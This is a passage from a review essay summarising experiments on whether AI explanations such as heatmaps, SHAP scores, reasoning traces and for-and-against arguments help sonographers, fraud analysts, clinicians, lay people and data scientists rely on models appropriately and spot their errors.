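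Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved. But the researchers could not predict who would improve from anything they had asked beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, so a hospital would have to test the explanations on its own staff to find out.

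Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the model's answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees that the model predicts 220 and settles on 213, the weight given to the model is 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 when participants saw only predictions, and 0.71 when they saw explanations too, again not a significant change. A high weight is desirable only if the model is closer to the truth than the person, so the researchers also measured how often people relied on the model when it was better than they were, or did not rely on it when it was worse. This share rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent with explanations, which could also be chance. Participants did become slightly more confident in their estimates.

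The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants could have done better by copying it. They may have had more reason than most professionals to defer to the model, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and are not trained to judge its age by eye.

### Fraud analysts

A 2021 experiment with three professional fraud analysts reported that explanations made their decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated it with the same analysts and online merchant under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. Half of the purchases in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in the new one, which matched the cases the analysts usually review. The new experiment also let the analysts pass a suspicious purchase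 to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it.

The biggest change was in how the researchers measured success. Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $1,000 as no worse than a blocked purchase of $10. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant. With the values they chose after talking to the analysts, the measure works out as

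regret = (0.8 × legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × fraud approved) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

where each term is an amount in dollars. Approving a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400, because the customer will probably come back. Blocking it costs only $80 on average, because many customers pay in another way or return later. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which includes the risk of attracting more fraud.

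The analysts saw the details of each purchase, then also a risk score from the merchant's model, and then the score with a list of the six features that mattered most to it. Three of the lists came from real explanation methods: LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees. Two were placebos. One contained features picked at random, and the other contained useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. There were 500 purchases in each condition:

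| Shown with the purchase | Regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 79.2 |
| Score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 |
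| Score and useless features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but barely reduced regret. They blocked fewer genuine purchases but caught hardly any more fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake. None of the real explanations improved on the score alone by any measure of correctness, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase. The times include a ten-minute penalty for every case referred to a senior analyst, so a small rise in referrals accounts for part of the delay.

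The change of measure can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, since explanations didn't raise accuracy in the new one either. The more realistic mix of purchases, the option to refer a case and the larger sample may all have mattered. The earlier experiment had only three analysts, so its result could also have been due to chance.

The analysts could tell the real explanations from the placebos, and rated the information as much worse when the features were random or useless. With real explanations they said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone, though their decisions were no better. However, they saw the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore the lists.

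### Positive results and missing controls

The wider literature on medical images looks more favourable. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

Many of these improvements may come from the predictions rather than the explanations, because the review includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. One of its positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent with predictions alone, and to 88.5 per cent when heatmaps were added, but the further gain of 0.8 percentage points was not significant. When the heatmaps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

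Other studies in the review that separated the two effects were no more encouraging. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured heatmaps than with predictions alone. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians did worse as the explanations became more detailed.

Many studies lack a control group that sees predictions without explanations, which is needed to tell whether the explanations themselves help. Twenty of the 51 studies asked clinicians to assess explanations without any formal comparison, so at most 31 could have included such a group. The number is probably lower, since some of those 31 compared explained predictions with no AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known trial of SHAP for this omission. In that trial, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with the system than without it, but none saw the predictions without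 the explanations.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners saw an AI's diagnoses of lung disease explained with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, which was above 95 per cent even when the AI was less reliable. Because the trial compared the formats only with each other, this could mean that all four helped or that none did. The cases also left little room for improvement.

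Trials that use only correct advice cannot show whether explanations make people more likely to follow bad advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a mark on the X-ray, and non-specialists gained more than radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit. The advice in both studies was always right, so anything that made people more inclined to follow it would have improved their results.

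Only six studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the AI's predictions 86 per cent of the time on cases chosen because the AI was wrong.

The two successes relied on explanations other than heatmaps. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which made them more accurate than the usual single prediction did. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the studies were small. The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual images comes from 118 people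 who were not medical experts.

Evidence from real clinical work is even scarcer. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies in real or nearly real practice, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency physicians received COVID-19 predictions with heatmaps during their normal shifts and did not change their diagnoses. In another study across three hospitals, explained predictions improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries.

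### Good advice that physicians ignore

Explanations might also help by persuading people to accept correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 physicians and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant saw every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The study can therefore compare predictions with and without explanations, which many other studies cannot.

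Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice and improved their diagnoses, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding.

This appears to be the *Lancet Digital Health* trial that Yesil (2026) describes in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, since the number of participants, the scans and the three conditions all match. According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. With that increase, a physician who was right 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But the 1.84 figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

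The advice was right in 80 per cent of cases, so participants had four chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could easily become the bigger problem. An annotation may also help the patient simply by drawing attention to a small bleed, which the physician can then see for herself without understanding how the model works.

Ignoring good advice seems to be common elsewhere. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, heart traces and other tests before seeing the AI's advice. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and the AI raised their accuracy by only two percentage points.

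### Explanations in words

A physician can check more in a written argument than in a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

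Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The 7.2-point gain is one of the clearest benefits of explanation in these trials, but its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The list of five diagnoses was no better than the single one, so giving reasons was not enough by itself to improve on a single diagnosis.

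The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it didn't. With 20 cases, that is one extra correct answer, so radiologists who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points without reading the reasoning. After Spitzer and colleagues allowed for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. A fairer test would give both groups the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only one.

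DHInsights reports on another study in which explanations from a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did, but the physicians' confidence became a better indicator of whether they were right. This could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague. The fraud analysts, by contrast, became more confident but did not perform better.

If a model's step-by-step reasoning mentions a mass behind the eye, a radiologist can look for it on the scan. If she finds it, she learns something about the patient, but not whether the model's answer depended on the mass.

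### One case at a time

These results are evidence against relying on busy professionals to catch a model's bad predictions by reading explanations. They are weaker evidence about whether explanations can help someone audit a model, because participants in the ultrasound study were dating pregnancies and spent less than 20 seconds on each image. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish the clinical use of explanations from debugging during development.

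The clinicians in the JAMA trial saw predictions from biased models in only three cases, mixed with sound predictions, and had to diagnose a patient each time. An auditor of the biased pneumonia model would have hundreds of predictions, could sort them by the patient's age, and would know that her job was to look for a flaw. She might notice that the maps kept highlighting bones, and could then test whether the output varied with age.

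Professionals may also never see the cases that would reveal a flaw. The merchant's software automatically approved most purchases with a risk score below 500 and declined most of those above 617, so the analysts mainly reviewed the ones in between. If the model had wrongly learned to treat some type of fraud as safe, those purchases would have received low scores and been approved without anyone reading an explanation.

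## Experiments with lay people

Lay people are easier to recruit than radiologists or fraud analysts, so experiments with them are often large enough to compare several kinds of explanation. Participants typically work online, judging apartment prices, loan applications or exam answers with an AI's help. They often don't know enough to tell whether the AI is right, so they have to rely on what they see on the screen to notice its mistakes.

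### Two early results

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw the full calculation, which multiplied features such as the number of bathrooms by fixed amounts and added the results. This is one of the simplest kinds of glass-box model.

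People who saw the calculation for a version of the model with only two features became better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The model made large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the calculation corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded those who saw it.

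The result qualifies Rudin's case for readable models. A developer who studies a model's curves before anyone uses it can spend hours on an odd one. These participants saw the formula while pricing an apartment, and understanding how the model added up its features did not make them notice that it was wrong about that apartment.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI's advice on whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and on questions from a law school entrance exam. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

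If an explanation makes people accept more of an AI's advice, whether right or wrong, the effect can look like an improvement. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. If people accept 70 per cent of both the good and the bad advice, they decide 62 cases correctly, accepting good advice in 56 and rejecting bad advice in 6. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates to 80 per cent, they decide 68 cases correctly, but they catch only four of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of six.

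### The cost of checking

Many researchers put over-reliance down to misplaced trust or mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh costs and benefits instead. In a simplified form, a person checks the AI's answer if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is what the person gains by catching a mistake, and c is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer pays 25 cents, checking is worth at most 5 cents per question. At $15 an hour, that pays for 12 seconds of work. Someone who accepts the answer without reading a long explanation may therefore be acting quite sensibly.

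According to this argument, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Some explanations highlighted the AI's route through the maze, so people could see whether it ran into a wall. On hard mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided, these explanations reduced over-reliance. The difficulty of the explanation and the money people could earn also affected over-reliance.

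This helps to explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. A highlighted route is enough to show people whether the answer is right, but a heatmap doesn't make it easier to tell whether a patient has pneumonia, and a list of scores for income and debt doesn't show whether an applicant will repay.

But the maze result concerns single errors. A person who sees the route hit a wall knows that the answer is wrong, but not what is wrong with the software that produced it. A flaw in a model can be easier to notice than a wrong answer. A bank clerk can't check whether an applicant would have repaid a loan, but can quickly see that a postcode is at the top of the list of reasons.

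Outside experiments, people seem to think about checking AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness that generative AI makes mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked its output, for example against other online sources. They may overstate how often they check, and the survey did not measure how many mistakes they catch.

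### The average effect of an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, which averages results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A ten-point gain may be large in one task and small in another, so Haag converted each result to a standardised effect size, which is roughly

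g = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores vary. The last column of the table shows how large each effect would be in a task where the standard deviation is 15 percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95 per cent confidence interval | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
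| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 7.8 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.4 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.8 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 4.2 |

Most of the benefit of AI with explanations therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. The explanation adds little, and in the most careful studies its effect can't be distinguished from zero. Studies had a higher risk of bias if, for example, they didn't describe how they assigned people to groups or dropped many participants from the analysis. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk of bias and 4 had a high risk.

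The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Results varied between studies, mostly because of a few outliers. Without them, the average effect was almost the same (0.10).

Individual studies have found both benefits and harms. In one, visitors to an art festival used an app to judge whether mushrooms were edible. Those who also saw which parts of the picture had influenced the app's verdict did better than those who saw only the verdict. In a study of abusive online comments, explanations led people to miss more of the abuse.

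Haag gives more detail about the tasks than about the participants. Most tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or rotten strawberries, need no professional training, and the summaries mention only one experiment with a medical population. The averages therefore probably describe mostly lay people.

The meta-analysis covers only classification tasks with right or wrong answers, and it leaves out experiments in which people predicted the model's output. It also measures accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer mistakes, as in the example of the 100 cases. It is therefore good evidence about how well people make decisions, but weak evidence about how well they find flaws.

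In one of the included experiments, which comes closer to the second question, participants made loan decisions with the help of a biased model. The bias came either from a protected attribute, such as gender, or from a feature that correlates with one, such as the university a person attended. Explanations that highlighted the influential factors generally improved participants' decisions, but also brought those decisions closer to the model's biases.

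### Learning from results

In most of these experiments, participants never find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes explanations look worse than they are. People who learn the correct answer after each case can gradually work out which explanations go with mistakes, whereas people who don't can judge an explanation only by how convincing it seems.

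A re-analysis of 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (effect size −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (effect size 0.3), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

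The comparison is suggestive at best. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. A typical participant also worked through just 30 cases in one session, which leaves little time to learn. In some jobs, full feedback is impossible; a bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

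### Chatbot answers

When a chatbot answers a question, it usually adds supporting details. These can help people catch a mistake if people can check them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself, and they looked for sources. In a controlled experiment, 308 people then answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses and varied whether the answer was right, whether it was explained, and whether it had links to sources.

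As in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer than when they saw no explanation.

Both helpful features, links and contradictions, fit the argument about the effort of checking. A link lets people look up a claim without searching for it, and people can see that two statements contradict each other without knowing which one is false. But the evidence on contradictions is limited, because the researchers did not add them deliberately and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any.

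Many current models also show a reasoning trace or a summary of one, which may not reflect what led to the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) describes an experiment that compared such traces with other kinds of explanation. The experiment used problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves.

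Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. The main measure was

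false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The figures are percentages, with 25 people in each group:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
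| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuaded people whether the answer was right or wrong. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument did make people accept more answers of both kinds, but the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it also helped people tell the two apart. They also write that explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer.

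Participants shown arguments on both sides had the lowest false trust, but it was only one percentage point lower than with the trace. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, by seven points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. On problems that participants said they could not solve, false trust was slightly lower with the trace (43.9 per cent) than with arguments on both sides (45.9 per cent).

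Which explanation is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from an everyday tool. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right nine times out of ten, those shown the trace would judge about 72 per cent of answers correctly, and those shown arguments on both sides about 66 per cent. The doubt raised by arguments on both sides is useful when there are many mistakes to catch, but otherwise it mostly leads people to reject correct answers.

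The participants' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. In 83 per cent of cases, they rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. Yet the argument came from a model that had not produced the answer, and the group that read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

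### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that a system should let the user decide which possibilities to consider and give evidence for and against each, without recommending one. Miller argues that a system that recommends something and then explains it leaves people with little to do except accept or reject it. With Miller's approach, a loan officer might compare "will repay" with "will default", and see that a steady job favours the first and high debts favour the second. Because the system makes no recommendation that she could accept without thinking, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

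The proposal takes more of the user's time, and it gives up the advantage of an AI that is more accurate than most of its users, like the one in the ultrasound trial. It is more attractive when the user has information the model lacks, or when the model's mistakes have serious consequences.

The May experiment tested only half of the idea, because participants still saw the AI's answer. Haag's meta-analysis includes another partial test, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They relied less on wrong predictions when the highlighted words included evidence against the prediction as well as for it, though their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This resembles the small trial in which clinicians did better after seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis.

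A much larger study suggests that offering alternatives is not enough. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online for checks that AI developers need, such as verifying facts, deciding whether an AI was lying and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer from a group of three.

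Without help, these groups answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet alone answered 65.3 per cent correctly. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the groups were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78 per cent.

The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, without indicating which it preferred. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, at 61.7 per cent with the list of answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions, but which questions people got right changed a lot. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help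 to 20.6 per cent with the list. On questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, it fell from 36.2 per cent to 21.8 per cent with the smaller questions. On questions the models got right, people did better with help than without it.

This is partly because the help came from the same models, so it was often wrong when they were. But people also missed right answers that were on the list. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of the people who chose from the list picked the right one in the task about lying, and 16 per cent in a task about emotions in conversations. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The list gave a reason for each answer but none against it, and a wrong answer may appeal to people for the same reasons that the model chose it.

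People often had nothing left to do on the smaller questions. In a quiz about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues present their comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The assistants also had no web search, which the models used for some questions when they worked alone.

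Shi and colleagues' suggestions for future work are close to Miller's. They propose asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without a verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

### Reading too much into an explanation

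Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who think it answers a question that it doesn't address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in *Explanation Navigator* with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who looked at three explanations of the score given to an applicant called Alex. These were SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation curves, which show how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

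The participants mostly understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked about something an explanation didn't show, the participants rarely pointed this out. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that.

Four of the nine thought that if a feature had counted against Alex, the SHAP scores showed which way to change it. One reasoned that the values must be too low and should go up. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference is unreliable. Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most to the original score, although those features may just be the easiest to change. All nine assumed that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important and that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

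Mistakes like these could easily cause people to miss a flaw in a model. If one applicant's counterfactual doesn't mention postcode, for example, a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignores postcodes.

Showing participants all three explanations side by side did not solve the problem. They tended to settle on the one they liked best and use it for every question. They took other explanations as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it and ignored them when they didn't. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why their first reading had been wrong. One participant learned from it that SHAP scores show importance, but still insisted on using the curves.

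Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, it might point out that a curve shows what would happen if a feature changed, not how much the feature contributed to the current score, and then display the SHAP scores.

They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP scores or curves. One third had no chatbot, one third had a version that explained what the explanation could not show, and one third had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave it, in per cent:

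| | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7 | 60.6 |

People who had used a chatbot also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. With SHAP scores, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6 per cent without a chatbot to 80.4 per cent with the full version, so people seem to have learned what the explanation meant, and not just to distrust it and choose "cannot tell" more often.

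The groups with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. Even with the full version, people drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the questions they could not have answered. The tasks did not include looking for flaws in the model, so the experiment shows that people can learn to read an explanation correctly, but not that they would then find more flaws.

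The remedy also depends on people asking questions. Participants had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two sample applicants before they could continue, but an applicant who believes she already understands her SHAP scores has little reason to ask any.

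## Experts and novices compared

The sonographers in the ultrasound trial and the online participants who priced apartments did different tasks with different models, so comparing their results can't show whether professionals need different explanations from lay people. A direct test requires showing the same explanations to people with different levels of expertise. Few studies do this, and most are small. None of those described here involved planting a flaw in a model and counting who found it.

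### Experience with machine learning

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Each participant worked in a copy of the same programming notebook, which contained the passenger data, the model, a SHAP tutorial and a set of SHAP charts. They thought aloud, ran their own code if they wanted to, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

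Expertise was difficult to measure. Self-ratings were useless because almost everyone rated themselves highly, so the researchers used a test of AI knowledge. Novices scored between 33 and 66 per cent, and experts 67 per cent or more. The first call for participants, on public forums, brought 400 responses with high scores. But the researchers found in interviews that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded that round, recruited again through universities and professional networks, and checked each person's level in an interview. Even the experts in the final group were no older than 30.

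The experts started from the data. They formed hypotheses, often wrote code to test them, and used SHAP as one check among several. The novices moved quickly to the model's outputs and took the SHAP charts as correct explanations of them. They also read the charts more closely, which may be why they answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 74.2 per cent for the experts. The groups were small, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

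A quiz about charts rewards careful reading more than suspicion, so the experts' reactions to odd outputs are better evidence about finding flaws. Some of the outputs suggested that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several experts noticed that something was wrong, but they blamed SHAP and took it as a further reason to ignore the charts. Only two recognised that SHAP might have exposed a problem in the data or the model. Rudin had warned that a strange explanation leaves a developer with two things to troubleshoot, the model and the explanation.

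The novices were more inclined than the experts to accept a chart and build a story around it. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and concluded that a prediction fitted this pattern. On the *Titanic*, women were in fact more likely to survive.

Experienced people can also trust these tools too much. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and other researchers found that data scientists misread and over-trusted tools such as SHAP and InterpretML. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that even trained professionals can mistake having an explanation for understanding the model. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work as showing that practitioners overlooked whether an explanation was faithful, and that some chose between explanations by the popularity of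 the method.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The *Titanic* experts distrusted SHAP, but several could not work out how it calculated its values, so their doubts were not much better founded than the earlier data scientists' trust.

Ratings show a similar but weak difference between novices and experts. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten machine-learning experts use DashAI, a program for training models without programming. It offered SHAP scores, curves showing the average effect of changing one feature, and a ranking of features by how much the model's performance dropped when their values were shuffled. Novices rated these explanations more highly overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness. Novices also reported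 more trust, but answers to the different items on the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another. At least 80 per cent of participants completed each task, but no task involved looking for a flaw.

### Trust in bare numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and failed in the same way, but one gave reasons for its moves in plain English, one only stated what it was doing ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

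The numbers were Q-values, estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot always picks the move with the highest value, so these numbers determined its moves. The English reasons came from a separate network, trained to produce plausible remarks like those of a person thinking aloud. Participants still ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall and the one with the numbers lowest.

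Both groups read more into the numbers than they could justify, for different reasons. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that stated its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and many thought they could use them to debug the robot. Few had worked out what the numbers were, although they had studied this type of algorithm and taken exams on it.

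Some of the online workers were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." As a group, they ranked the robot that stated its moves above the one with the numbers on confidence, friendliness, understandability and their willingness to give it a second chance, but not on intelligence. They liked the plain statements because these let them check that the robot was doing what it said.

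Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, and point out that Q-values can't show why the robot rates one move above another. That verdict is a little harsh on the students, because many said only that the numbers might be useful once they knew what they meant, and a real developer could look up what the numbers mean. The study recorded rankings and people's reasons for them, so it can't show whether the students would have debugged the robot better than the online workers.

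### Specialists and other physicians

Expertise in the subject matter may have a different effect from expertise in machine learning. The trial described earlier, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, included 222 physicians. Marks on the X-ray improved the accuracy of those in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66 per cent (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41 per cent (p = 0.120).

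The results do not show that explanations help non-specialists more than specialists, even though only the non-specialists' gain was statistically significant. Judging from the p-values, each gain is uncertain by two or three percentage points in either direction, so the difference of about two points between them could easily be chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and in the hardest of the six cases analysed, the marks seemed to help them considerably too.

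In a more recent study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted how patients would do on immunotherapy. Both groups predicted better with the tool, but it showed the model's prediction together with SHAP scores, so the predictions alone may account for the gain.

### Kinds of knowledge

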